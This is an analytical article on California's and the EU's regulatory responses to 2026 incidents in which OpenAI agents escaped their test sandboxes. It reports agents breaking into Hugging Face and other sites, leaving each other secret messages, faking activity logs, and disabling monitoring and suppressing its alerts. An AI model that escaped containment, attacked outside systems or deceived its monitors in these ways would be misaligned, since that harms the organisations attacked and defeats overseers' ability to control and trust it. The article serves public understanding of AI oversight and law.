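In July 2026, OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. A month earlier, OpenAI models had accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, which summarizes the state's lawsuit. By July, SB 53 had been in force for half a year, and the European Commission was about to gain its power to fine.

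According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, told it days later. But Mission Local reported that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. That same month, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of this only when Reuters reported it in September.

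Hugging Face shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI then informed the European Commission before it told the public, as a Commission official confirmed at a 31 July briefing covered in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The dates below for the attack and OpenAI's discovery of it come from the company's August technical report.

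| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity; its agents hijack a German website | Mission Local |
| June | OpenAI models access non-public Australian government data | International Business Times UK |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | KQED |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI |
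| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the European Commission | The Indian Express |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident publicly | Associated Press |

In October an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had notified the affected organizations.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The statute recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

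1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

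The break-in was a loss of control, but it injured nobody, and there is no sign that it came near the law's thresholds for a catastrophe.

Only the fourth category is debatable. The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to produce the deception itself. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which OpenAI had apparently not set out to test. Snow's conclusion may still be right, since the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't say how to measure that.

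A later discovery fits the fourth category better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press. If the agents did so deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

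The gap in the law caused the state little delay in the case of the Hugging Face attack. If the 15-day limit had applied from 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. The gap matters more when a company stays silent. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 required OpenAI to report only those that hurt someone or met the fourth definition.

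The Office of Emergency Services defends the limit, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A small office could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. But a model that breaks into another company without hurting anyone may reveal the same weakness as one that later kills people. A threshold based on danger rather than injury would let the state learn about the break-in.

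Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. His claim is plausible because SB 1047 defined an incident by whether it increased the risk of serious harm, and included models acting without a user's request. But Wiener was running for Congress on his record, and in July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

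A reporting duty would not have answered every important question either. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack, but only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well the relevant safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". A public investigator with the power to demand documents could pursue that question without needing OpenAI to agree on the scope.

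### California's lawsuit and its proposals

Bonta tried to do this under the state's general laws. He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October. In the complaint he filed on 16 November, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. No court has yet ruled on either account.

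Bonta seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the fine.

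OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out has some merit, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into outside organizations in 2026. But the claim that OpenAI made misleading promises depends on OpenAI's own promises and conduct, not on what happened at other companies.

The suit is also some evidence against the fear that California depends too much on AI companies to act against them. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn the state's multibillion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but one case can't show whether dependence delayed the suit or made other officials more cautious.

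Two days after the suit, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026). These proposals address gaps in SB 53, which lets developers choose their own safety thresholds, doesn't provide for routine inspections and gives no official the power to stop a dangerous test. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

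OpenAI had made a narrower proposal on 22 August. According to Engadget, it asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack and applies even if no one is hurt. But under a monitoring duty alone, a developer that detected a break-in might not have to report it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes the proposal as a change of emphasis for OpenAI, which in 2025 had warned about the burden of fragmented state rules.

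### The Commission's requests for information

The European Commission began by sending questions on 24 August to providers of the most advanced models around the world, its first requests under its new powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they couldn't break out of.

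The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* reports that by 6 October the Commission had sent more than 30 requests on subjects ranging from copyright to cybersecurity. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

In November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies more specific questions the previous Friday, 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. She said the companies' incident reports did not give the Commission a full picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The hijacked German website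 could be one of those cases, although the article doesn't identify them.

Virkkunen also said the reports were incomplete because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission also asked in November how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, although the decision might be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 4 December the Commission had not confirmed any formal proceedings over the incidents, although some outlets had described its October requests as an investigation.

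Nothing suggests that the Commission has decided to let a breach go unpunished, although four months of questions can look lenient. It needs evidence that will survive a challenge in court, and many of the facts are in the companies' records. But a slow start may lead developers to expect little enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the group that scored companies' safety frameworks, as saying that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". In November several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use the full range of powers if necessary.

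### Does the AI Act cover a company's internal tests?

Any formal case may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is meant to let laboratories experiment without first meeting the rules for a finished product.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, think this leaves a gap. They argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Constantin reports that some lawyers read the exemption the same way. On this view, the Commission could examine whether OpenAI's commercial models were safe but couldn't penalize the company for poorly isolating a test of an unreleased model.

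The Commission rejects that reading. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. Another official conceded that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing itself, but said the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

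The Act's wording gives the Commission some support. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would have little effect if the duty began only after release. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. The lawmakers could answer that an explicit exemption for testing should prevail over one word in a list of duties. They could also argue that the duty covers only risks that are created during development and remain when the model is sold.

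Which model OpenAI was testing also matters to the exemption for activity before a model reaches the market. OpenAI said the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. Only the prototype was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe at the time of the test, the exemption would be hard to apply to it. OpenAI might reply that a version without its usual safeguards was a different model. The prototype is a harder case for the Commission because, according to Diario TI, OpenAI never intended to release it.

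The Commission would also need to show an effect in Europe. Many Europeans use Hugging Face, but it is an American company, so a break-in there doesn't by itself prove a European effect. This would explain why the Commission asked which incidents had affected organizations in the EU.

If the Commission is right that the rules apply only after a model escapes, officials can punish a developer for a poorly isolated test but may be unable to inspect the test beforehand. The prospect of a fine still gives a developer a reason to check its test environments, but it may not be enough protection against an escape that nobody can reverse, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control. An amendment requiring developers to isolate and monitor tests of dangerous models would remove much of the uncertainty without restricting ordinary research.

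### Other authorities

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so other authorities have relied mostly on general laws. In August a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that its conduct posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" and might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). In September Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI developers.

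The Federal Trade Commission is examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The commission enforces federal consumer-protection and competition law and can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it has no frontier safety law to enforce.

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe and reliable, and that the chatbot encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users.

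Florida and California both rely on consumer-protection and nuisance law, although Florida's case concerns a product's users and California's concerns an internal test. These older laws let a state act without waiting for a new statute. But a court hearing Florida's case would decide little about how to isolate a test, and neither state can cite a detailed standard that specifies in advance what a developer must do.

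### Pressure from Washington

President Trump has opposed European enforcement against American technology companies in general. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. At home, he has refused to slow AI development. When he and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord in late September, he vowed never to "stifle" the technology.

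No published evidence shows that these threats delayed the Commission's AI cases, and the Google fine shows that the Commission will penalize an American company despite them. Legal doubt about the exemption and the AI Office's small staff could also explain the slow pace. American export controls have affected European oversight more directly. According to The New Indian Express, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can demand access from a provider, but the provider's own government may issue a conflicting order.

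The pressure may ease. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and surveys cited by the Financial Times found that this was partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk, citing the same newspaper, writes that the EU now sees a better chance of a global agreement on AI. But the new Congress can't simply order the President to stop objecting to European fines, and he can veto its bills.

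### Did the companies act faster than the law?

OpenAI paused work several times without an order from a regulator:

- **July.** On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.
- **August.** On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training intended to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
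- **September.** After an agent in training got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, then reported that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

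The companies moved faster than the regulators. OpenAI's August pause came before the Commission's first information requests and California's formal investigation, and no public record shows that, by 4 December, any authority had ordered a developer to halt training. The pauses were also more than symbolic, because delaying a flagship model costs money and lets competitors catch up.

Regulators act more slowly than companies partly because they have to take more steps first. A company can stop its own training run by instructing its staff, but a regulator has to establish the facts, find a legal basis and give the company a chance to reply. These steps protect companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders. It would be fairer to compare a company's decision to stop a run with an emergency power to suspend a dangerous test for a few days while officials investigate. SB 53 contains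 no such power, and the Commission reads the AI Act's rules on testing as applying only after a model has escaped.

The pauses also don't show what the companies would have done without the threat of legal action. By 18 August the Commission could fine them, and state and federal officials were watching closely. OpenAI may have acted out of concern for safety, fear of penalties or worry about its reputation, and its announcements don't show which of these motives it had.

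The companies also decided how much work to stop and when to resume it. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August without needing approval from anyone outside the company. About three weeks later, another agent evaded its controls. This doesn't prove that OpenAI resumed too soon, since a different weakness may have been responsible and the company did stop the affected run.

In early September, the main legislators behind the three state AI laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing development, with independent verification. They wrote that AI advances were "likely to exceed the current speed of government action", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but insisted that such a pact would not replace legislation. A common framework would reduce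 the disadvantage of pausing alone, although any company could still leave it.

Legal pressure has produced some information that the voluntary measures had not. OpenAI had published a technical report and let in outside investigators by the end of August, but Bonta's account of more than 80 losses of control comes from what the company later told his office. He says OpenAI still refuses to give detailed information about all of them, and he can ask a court to compel disclosure.
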